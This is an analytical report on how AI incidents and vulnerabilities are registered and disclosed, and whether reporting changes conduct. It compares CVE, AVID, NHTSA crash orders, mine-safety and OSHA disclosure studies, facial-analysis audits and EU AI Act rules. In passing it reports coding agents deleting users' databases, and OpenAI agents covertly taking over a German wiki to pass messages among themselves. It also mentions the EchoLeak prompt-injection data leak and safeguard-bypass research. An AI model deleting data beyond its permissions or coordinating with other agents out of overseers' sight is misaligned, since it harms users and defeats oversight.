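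At a July meeting on AI held by the CVE Program, people who handle vulnerability reports indicated that their workloads had risen sharply, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). They disagree about how serious the situation is. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a speaker at the hacker conference DEF CON who argued that some flaws don't matter and that security teams need to persuade their bosses that never patching a flaw can be a reasonable choice.

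CISA's list of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the registry. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, 45% more than its figure for 2025, while new CVE records more than doubled. There was about one addition for every 330 new records, although some of the additions were older flaws. Perhaps most flaws AI finds are of little use to attackers, or attackers haven't exploited them yet. CISA may also not know about some attacks.

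The CVE Program is testing rules for frontier AI researchers who issue CVE numbers themselves. It wants them to use AI to judge whether a flaw matters for security in realistic conditions, and not to assign a number if it doesn't. It also wants them to help remove duplicates and pace their disclosures. This is sensible, because if a model finds 1,000 flaws in a week, other people have to deal with all of them. They would have much less work if the finder also supplied a tested patch for each flaw.

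AI incident trackers have the same problem on a smaller scale. No product team could read everything AIM adds. With little effort, AIID or the OECD could apply CISA's conditions and publish a short list of incidents in which the harm is well documented, the cause is known and a remedy exists. The cases in which agents deleted databases might provide several entries, since a developer can limit an agent's permissions. Engineers would probably get more use from 20 such cases than from another 2,000 news summaries.

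### Which AI flaws get CVE numbers

AI products also contain ordinary software, and bugs in that software get CVE numbers like any others. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those concerning the AI supply chain, and those involving "adversarial AI", in which an attacker targets the AI itself. A flaw can get a CVE number even when a language model's response to hostile text is part of the problem, as with EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed confidential data.

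A working group at the CVE Program has drafted guidance on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. It found that most issues arise in the applications built around AI models, not in the models themselves, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. That makes these flaws much easier to handle, because an application has versions and a vendor can patch it.

It is unclear whether Incident 1672, in which GPT-5.6 Sol emptied Bruno Lemos's database, would qualify for a CVE number. CVE's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Lemos lost data, but nobody attacked the system, and the agent was trying to do what he had asked. The case for a CVE number would be much stronger if a finder showed that a stranger could trigger the same deletion, even though the missing safeguard and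 the damage might be identical.

### Why a model's behavior is harder to register

The CVE system connects a flaw to specific versions of code, as an older edition of the CVE Program's rules puts it. Compare the Node.js flaw with the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o:

| What the registry needs | Node.js flaw | Flattery in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| An exact version | The project named the affected release lines | OpenAI changed the model's behavior while its name stayed the same |
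| A repeatable trigger | The same kind of input reaches the same faulty code | The model flattered users in some conversations more than others |
| A complete fix | An update repairs the faulty code | OpenAI restored a March version that was also too flattering |
| A list of who is affected | Scanners can find machines with the old version | Nobody could scan for the people who had trusted bad advice |

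Without a reliable trigger, a flaw is hard to reproduce and a fix is hard to verify. Suppose a coding agent deletes a live database in one of every 200 runs of some task. A vendor that tried the task 100 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no deletions, and might then close the report as impossible to reproduce. After attempting a fix, the vendor would need about 600 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 200. If the fix only halved the rate, the vendor would need more than 9,000 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

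A developer can run a test that many times, but a customer who has lost one database usually can't. A useful record of this kind of flaw would therefore include the test, the settings and the number of failures in a stated number of runs. "Fixed" would mean that the failure rate had fallen below an agreed level. Agreeing on that level is the difficult part, because one deletion in 10,000 runs might be acceptable in a test environment and intolerable at a hospital.

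Retraining a model can also make something else worse. Software patches sometimes do this too, and CISA will take a flaw off its list if the vendor's update causes a bigger problem than the flaw. An engineer can usually read a small patch and see what it affects, but nobody can read a retrained model that way, so developers have to find the side effects by testing.

When a developer runs an AI model on its own servers, as OpenAI does, a fix doesn't have to wait for thousands of organizations to patch their own machines, which is the slow part of software repair. Developers lose this advantage when they release a model's weights for anyone to download, because they can't update or recall copies on other people's computers.

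Flaws are even harder to handle in products built on someone else's model. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved products from Cursor, Anthropic and Railway. A business that buys software often doesn't know which model is inside it, so the people using it may not realize that a warning about the model applies to them. Suppliers could solve much of this by giving customers a machine-readable list of the models in each product, as some already do for software components. They would have to update the list whenever they switched models.

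### Registries made for AI

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) avoids many of these problems by using a much broader definition. According to Dixon and Frase, it counts any weakness in an AI system that can cause an incident. The flattering model and a hiring model trained on biased records would both qualify. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, say AVID aims to store ways to test for and reduce each category of harm.

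The broad definition makes the entries harder to use automatically. "This model is biased" could describe thousands of systems to different degrees, so a scanner has nothing definite to look for. AVID also lacks the organizations that give CVE its influence. No government has set a deadline for fixing AVID entries. There appears to be no published study of whether developers have fixed them, and a good one would be difficult for now because AVID has so few reports.

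MITRE took a narrower approach in October 2024, when it launched an AI incident sharing scheme with companies that included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. An organization reports an attack on a system that uses AI, or a failure of one, and MITRE shares an anonymous version with a trusted group. Companies could disclose details this way that they wouldn't give a journalist. But outsiders can't see the reports or check whether anyone acted on them, as with the Frontier Model Forum. Here too, there appears to be no public evidence that a shared report changed a product.

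MITRE's scheme benefits from reporting to security teams, who already know what to do with a report. They have on-call staff, patching routines and often the authority to take a system offline. This is a good practical argument for McGregor's advice that governments begin with security incidents. The risk is that governments stop there, in which case the system would not cover a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

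### Reporting flaws without losing an account

Researchers can download Node.js and test a private copy without asking anybody, but to test ChatGPT or Claude they need an account, which the company can close. Terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that reveals flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing an account or suing. The policy also may not cover testing a chatbot for bias or flattery, which is not obviously security research.

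*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a three-part system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form for flaw reports and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would run disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it affects.

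Models from different companies often share a weakness, so someone who finds a way around one model's safeguards may have found a way around several others. Today they would have to contact each company separately. The Frontier Model Forum's members can pass such findings to each other, but a small company that has adapted an open-weight model isn't part of that exchange.

A safe harbor creates a risk for developers, because someone trying to misuse a model can claim to be a researcher, and the company may not be able to tell the difference from the conversation alone. Testing rules help, such as requiring researchers to use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and report promptly. Software companies faced the same objection when they began inviting strangers to look for bugs, and many now pay them to do it.

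Flaw reporting for AI has had at least one substantial trial. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at DEF CON in August 2024 where 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to demonstrate a flaw with evidence, and a panel from OLMo's safety program decided whether it called for a change to the model's documentation. Successful participants received money. This is a rare case in which flaw reports reached people with the authority to act and led to recorded decisions. However, the changes were to the model's documentation, not its behavior, and the developer had agreed before the event to judge the reports.

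Adoption elsewhere has been partial. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find ways around particular safeguards, such as those meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. These programs cover dangers the companies were already worried about. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one group of patients needs a much broader program and a published promise that the company won't close their account.

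Developers could make their response measurable without revealing dangerous details. For each outside report, a company could record the date it arrived, whether staff reproduced the flaw, and the date and result of any fix, then publish the totals every quarter. If some finders set a publication deadline and others didn't, researchers could start to test whether the threat of publication makes AI developers fix flaws faster, a question Arora and colleagues studied with software vendors. They would have to allow for severity, since finders would probably treat the most dangerous flaws differently here too.

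## Cases where reported or published safety facts changed conduct

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, requires companies it names to report crashes involving their driving software on American roads. It publishes most of these reports and states what prompted each of its investigations. For this one kind of AI, outsiders can therefore often trace a crash report to an official and then to a change in the software.

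### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order covers driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, and automated driving systems such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A company has to report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

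NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, except for some minor crashes |

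The reporting period starts when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't checked the claim. Failing to report can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment mostly loosened the rules. Companies no longer have to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however minor, and they now have five days instead of one to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Five days seems a reasonable compromise. The loss of information is more serious for driver assistance, where companies no longer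 have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. If a Tesla on Autopilot leaves the road and wrecks its suspension, the crash may now go unreported if no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected proposals to add near misses, miles driven and outside verification, mostly because they would create extra work for companies. The agency plans to make the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, a permanent regulation.

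The order currently names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year from them. Each takes around two hours of staff time, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's. The labor costs the whole industry about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report. This estimate excludes the cost of any lawsuit a report might encourage, but it suggests that paperwork alone is a weak objection to reporting serious AI incidents.

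### From crash reports to changed software

NHTSA's investigation files include a "Prompted By" line, which is direct evidence of what information the agency acted on. There is almost no such evidence for AI incident trackers.

On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. The investigation file, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites crash reports filed under the agency's crash-reporting order. Investigators had watched videos of 16 crashes in which Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid something in the road. A human operator was behind the wheel in every crash, and one person reported a minor injury.

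Avride recalled the software in all 223 of its vehicles that August, but the recall is not a clear success for reporting. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride wrote, the company had released the main fixes between January and March and finished installing them on April 27, nine days before the investigation opened. It evidently learned from its own crashes, without help from federal regulators.

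NHTSA's questions still led Avride to review the crashes alongside its records of near misses and operator takeovers, and to formally declare a defect. In July, Avride also released another update that warns the operator of a likely collision. The report doesn't explain why Avride added the warning, but the company was answering NHTSA's questions at the time, so the investigation is a plausible cause.

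The recall report also helps other developers more than a typical tracker entry does, because NHTSA's form covers the defect, its cause, a chronology and the remedy. Avride's account of the cause is vague (the system could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence"), but its description of the remedy is usable. The new software blocks a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict with other traffic. The OECD's AIM entry on these crashes, *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026), is dated May 8, by which time the main fix was in every car.

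#### Tesla

The largest recall connected with the order concerned Autopilot. NHTSA began investigating after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes, 510 of which came from reports under the order, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

The crashes showed that drivers had stopped paying attention even though they had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these to work out when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59, it was visible for at least five seconds before the crash.

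In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to strengthen those checks. How much the order contributed is debatable. The investigators had already analyzed 446 earlier crashes in more depth, and the 510 crashes reported under the order led them to similar conclusions. They might well have reached the same conclusions without the order, though with less evidence that the problem was continuing.

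NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the remedy in almost 99% of the cars by January 2026. Wireless updates made this high rate possible, but the rate doesn't show whether the remedy fixed the problem. When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. One part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road. NHTSA found that drivers could turn this part on and off at any time, even while driving.

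A later case comes closer to showing that filing a report can itself prompt a change. In November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more ambitious driver assistance system, was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash on June 27, 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began developing an update the next day to the software that detects when glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view.

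The one-day gap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the same discovery may have led Tesla both to file the report and to start the update. In that case, Tesla might have started the update even without a duty to report. The update also may not have been enough. By Tesla's own analysis, it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes NHTSA identified, and in March 2026 the agency still didn't know which cars had it. NHTSA then moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, which can lead to a recall.

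Some investigations end with software changes and no recall. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners summon a parked Tesla with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency knew of about 100 crashes, none of which caused injuries.

#### Cruise and Waymo

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. A suspension and recall followed, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. Investigators can seldom catch such an omission from the report alone, so NHTSA's reporting order depends on other evidence, which in this case was video.

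Waymo's record is closer to Avride's. In May 2025, after NHTSA had investigated for a year, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis that tended to hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. It had already installed better software by the end of 2024.

Waymo's robotaxis also drove past stopped school buses. The order didn't require Waymo to report this, because passing a bus illegally isn't a crash. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 because of a news report, and Waymo issued a recall that December. The problem evidently continued, since CBT News reported in November 2026 that NHTSA had opened a query into the recall covering 2,895 vehicles.

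### What the crash data can't show

The school bus case shows the order's largest gap, and so does an investigation of Teslas running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents. Owners' complaints supplied 44 of them, only three of which were crashes. The other 14 came from reports under the order and from the media, and 11 were crashes. If NHTSA had relied on the order alone, it would have missed most of the warnings that did not involve a crash. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

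The order also can't show which company's cars are safest, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but the published files contain only the crash counts. NHTSA says it uses the order as an early warning and can ask for mileage once it investigates. That is reasonable for the agency, but it doesn't help a customer or a rival company reading the files.

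Companies that monitor their cars closely look more dangerous, so a carmaker could reduce its apparent crash count by monitoring its cars less. Robotaxi operators record nearly everything. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that makers of driver assistance systems often learn about a crash only if the owner complains. Tesla collects more data than most carmakers, but it mostly receives that data when an air bag or similar device has gone off, which happens in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

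Reports can also arrive late. In October 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla after noticing numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In the visibility investigation, Tesla described problems with its internal data that may have caused it to miss some crashes.

Other developers get less from the files than NHTSA does, because a company can ask the agency to keep confidential the three items that engineers elsewhere would most want to read: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative.

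The order also doesn't set any standard for how the software should drive. The NTSB investigated fatal crashes of Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and lists insufficient federal oversight of partial automation among the safety issues. That may be starting to change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

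The order provides good evidence that officials used the reports, but much weaker evidence that companies would not have changed their software without the reports. Both Avride and Waymo had fixed most of the problem before the recall. Separating the effect of reporting from other causes requires a comparison group, and the best example of such a comparison comes from mining.

### Mine safety records that moved to a new place

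American mines have long had to report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency whose inspectors also cite mines for violations. The agency put these records on its website, where anybody could look up a particular mine. In that respect they resembled an AI incident database, although they were far more complete.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. That summer Congress included a provision on mines in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation. It required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their regular financial reports, and to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger at a mine.

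Hardly any of this information was new, which makes the law unusually useful for research. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were SEC-registered with mines whose owners were not. Both groups had the same inspectors and public records, but only the registered owners had to repeat theirs to investors. If the two groups' safety records had been changing in parallel before the law, a gap that opened afterward would measure the effect of repeating the information.

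Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the registered owners' mines relative to the others. Labor productivity fell by roughly 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some output for safety rather than only improving their paperwork. The drop in citations also suggests that safety improved, because inspectors write the citations, while injury counts depend on mines reporting their own injuries.

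The study may help explain why AI incident databases have so little visible effect. The mine owners already knew their own safety records, and anyone else with an internet connection could look them up, so their problem can't have been ignorance, which is McGregor's explanation for repeated failures. Their conduct changed when the same facts appeared in a document that investors read and executives sign. If the result carries over to AI, a database could be accurate, complete and free, and still have little effect until somebody puts its contents in front of different readers.

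It isn't clear which readers of the disclosures mattered most. Christensen and colleagues found signs that the stock market responded to them, so executives may have worried about the share price. Executives may also have started asking questions because they had to approve a page of injury figures every quarter. An AI policy that required executives to sign an internal incident report would use this second mechanism without needing investors to care.

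The comparison calls for caution because the registered owners were generally larger companies, which may have faced extra pressure from the press or their insurers after a disaster at a listed company's mine. Comparing their mines with others accounts for changes that affected the whole industry, but not for changes that mainly affected big companies. The paper examines such explanations and concludes that the wider spread of the information was the more likely cause. Either way, I would expect a smaller effect for AI, because incident counts aren't comparable across AI companies in the way that injury counts roughly are across mining companies.

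The mining rule also required specific numbers for specific mines, so a company could not comply by warning that mining may be dangerous. Companies' current statements about AI in their securities filings are very different.

### A press release and the firms next door

Mine owners were reacting to disclosures about themselves. The people who run incident databases mostly hope to influence companies that were not involved in the original event, and workplace safety provides good evidence on this kind of influence.

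In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers, generally those with penalties of about $40,000 or more. A $41,000 fine might put an employer's name in the local newspaper, while a $39,000 fine for much the same violations usually did not. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment, comparing what happened around employers just above it and just below it.

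When a penalty was just high enough for a press release, OSHA later found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers than when it fell just short. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The cutoff rules out several other explanations. Employers on both sides of it had been inspected and heavily fined, so neighboring employers had similar reason to fear that inspectors were active nearby, but the publicity differed. Johnson's evidence suggests that the neighboring employers were trying to avoid trouble with their own workers, who might read the story and demand better conditions or leave.

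OSHA's press releases led firms that had no part in the original violation to improve, which should encourage people who run incident databases. But AIID entries lack much of what made the press releases work. The releases reported an official finding with a dollar figure, and they reached people who lived near similar workplaces, including some who worked there. An AIID entry about a coding agent usually rests on allegations, and it reaches whoever visits the site.

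An AI regulator could repeat the experiment quite easily by publicizing every penalty above a fixed amount. Researchers could then test whether competing products improved more after penalties just above that amount than after those just below it.

### Naming companies in a facial analysis audit

In an early case from AI, products improved after researchers published test results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were much less accurate for women with darker skin than for anyone else.

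Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, adding two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The errors for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
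| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Each named company released a new version within months of the first audit. Outsiders measured the same behavior before and after these releases, so this is better evidence of a changed AI model than anything in the incident trackers.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their products in 2017, so it is impossible to tell whether they had since improved or got worse. It also covers only five companies. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ might have been better at this kind of work to begin with, although their 2017 results don't suggest it. These three companies also knew which faces the auditors had used and could have concentrated on similar ones. Still, errors at Microsoft and Face++ fell so far so soon after the audit that publication very probably played a part.

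Amazon disputed the second audit when it came out. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments without a federal law. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. The audits had given campaigners evidence to use, but the protests seem a more likely explanation for the timing. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender, which had shown the most precisely measured improvement in this literature.

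### Scores for openness that rose and then fell

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index to put similar pressure on the developers of large AI models. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it discloses where its training data came from or how much computing power it used.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
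|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024, an apparent quick success for public scoring, came from a change in method. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but asked companies to submit it for the second. The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Without those answers, the average score would have been about 41, only slightly above the first edition's.

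I think it is still a real gain that companies published information they had kept private after researchers asked them to. The index may have succeeded where AIID's response form failed because a company that ignored the index would publicly score lower than its competitors.

After that gain, the index's average score fell 17 points by the end of 2025, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Some of the decline reflects tougher questions and a different group of companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. But companies also became less open. Meta, for example, had published a detailed technical report on an earlier generation of its Llama models but published none for Llama 4. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM sells mostly to businesses, which may ask for this kind of documentation before they buy.

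Openness is also only a step toward safer conduct. A company could answer every question in the index and still launch a harmful product.

### What the effective cases have in common

In each of these cases somebody published or reported facts about a named organization, in a form that allowed some comparison, to a reader who could make bad results expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that makes the last of these essential: disclosure leads to accountability only if the people who receive it can impose consequences. The cases differ in how fully they meet these conditions:

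| Case | Who is named | What a reader can compare | Who can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle crash reports | The manufacturer or operator | Individual crashes, but not crash rates | NHTSA, through recalls and penalties |
| Mine safety records | The mine's owner | Citations and injuries | Investors |
| OSHA press releases | The employer that OSHA fined, but not the neighbors that improved | Penalties | Workers |
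| Facial analysis audits | The developer | Error rates on the same photographs | Customers and the press |
| Transparency index | The developer | Scores, though the questions change | Perhaps some business customers |

Five cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, especially since four were chosen because conduct changed. The OSHA study suggests that a company may not need to be named itself if it can easily imagine being next. The vehicle order suggests that a powerful reader can partly make up for a poor measure. Because NHTSA can demand the video, it doesn't need crash rates to notice that a car keeps changing lanes into other cars.

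AI incident trackers do worst on the last two columns. AIID names a developer where it can, but its entries differ too much in scale for a count to show which company is more careful. Most people who could make an incident expensive for a developer, such as a large customer choosing between two coding agents, have no routine for checking AIID's entries. A customer could create one by asking each bidder to list its recorded incidents and what it changed after each, and considering the answers when it chooses.

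## What trackers and observatories have changed in law, and what the reporting laws require

AI developers can refuse to list their incidents when a customer asks, but the European Union and three American states require them to report some kinds. People who run trackers influenced part of the European approach. But most of the required reports go to officials who keep them confidential, so other developers may learn very little from them.

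### From AIID to the standards bodies

According to McGregor, AIID influenced rules first through the OECD's common reporting framework, a shared outline for describing AI incidents, and then through the standards work that this framework prompted at ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ETSI is a European standards organization that covers telecommunications and computing.

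The first step is plausible because McGregor belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts and has written for the OECD about incident reporting. The second rests on McGregor's own account. The two bodies' committee papers could confirm it, for example if the original proposal for either standard cites the OECD framework.

Even a confirmed link would not show that a product had changed. A reporting standard affects what a company records after something goes wrong. If the standard covered the model version and the agent's permissions, which AIID's entries usually lack, companies would have a reason to keep those details, but it wouldn't require them to act on the information.

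The evidence that trackers influenced European regulators is firmer. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how companies should report under the EU's AI Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft emphasizes that the EU intends to align its monitoring with international standards, including the OECD's AIM and its reporting framework. This is close to uptake, because officials pointed to a tracker while deciding what to ask of companies. It doesn't show what they would have asked otherwise, but comparing successive drafts of the template with the OECD framework might.

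The AI Act is weaker evidence of the OECD's influence on law than it looks. Its four kinds of serious harm closely match the OECD's, but the dates suggest that the EU did not copy them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the OECD's report defining AI incidents came out shortly after the European Parliament announced corrections to the Act's text in April 2024. The OECD may have borrowed from the EU, or officials may have exchanged drafts.

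### What OECD.AI can show

A policy observatory has trouble proving its influence because it lists a policy after a government has announced it, so the entry can influence only later policies elsewhere.

The OECD's clearest effect in this area is on vocabulary. Sidhu and colleagues find its definition of an AI incident in AIM, in the common reporting framework and in Dixon and Frase's proposal for mandatory reporting. A shared definition lets regulators compare their incident counts and reduces conflicting duties for companies that operate in several countries. But a ministry can adopt the definition without changing the regulations it had planned.

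Good evidence that an observatory altered a decision would be a bill that changed after its drafters consulted the site, or a briefing that cites another country's results and recommends copying its law. Outsiders can trace a change in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, though not to an observatory. An early version tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, and New York's legislators probably didn't need the OECD to learn about it.

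Researchers could look for similar traces elsewhere by using text-matching software to compare each new AI law with everything OECD.AI held while legislators were drafting it. They could then interview the drafters to learn where they found any passages they borrowed. This might reveal more influence than is visible now, since officials rarely credit the website where they first read a foreign law.

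### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The provider, which is usually the developer, must report any serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

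- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline is two days for the infrastructure cases, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most others. These are outer limits, because the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider therefore can't wait for a complete diagnosis, which is sensible because it may never get one.

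Reports go to the market surveillance authorities of the country where the incident occurred. These national regulators check whether products comply with EU law and can order a company to correct a product or take it off the market.

The rules could eventually expose harms that news-based trackers miss. For example, if a credit-scoring model unlawfully discriminates against people from certain postcodes, the lender's supplier would have to report it even if no journalist had written about it. A&O Shearman notes that financial companies already report major computer incidents under another EU law, so they must file an additional report under the AI Act only when fundamental rights are involved, as with discriminatory loan approvals. But the supplier or the lender still has to notice the discrimination, and neither gains much by looking for it.

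None of this has much practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The delay does not appear to cover Article 73 itself. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, at least in countries that have set them up. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and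 until those apply, it is hard to see which company Article 73 could bind.

### General-purpose models and the German wiki

Article 55 of the Act places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets limits of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

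The EU's powers to enforce this duty took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and request access to them, although The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people when those powers began. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying rules, refusing to take corrective measures or supplying incomplete information.

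OpenAI's report about the wiki was an early test. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. Less than a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information about any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

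A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard. Regnier said that a report is "not just a tick-box" and must describe the planned measures precisely. This gives the AI Office a written statement of what the developer intends to change, which most AIID entries lack.

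The case also exposed two gaps. First, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki posts, so it is unclear whether they were a serious incident. Second, the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, but developers may run their most capable agents internally for months before that. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that similar incidents in the future may not be.

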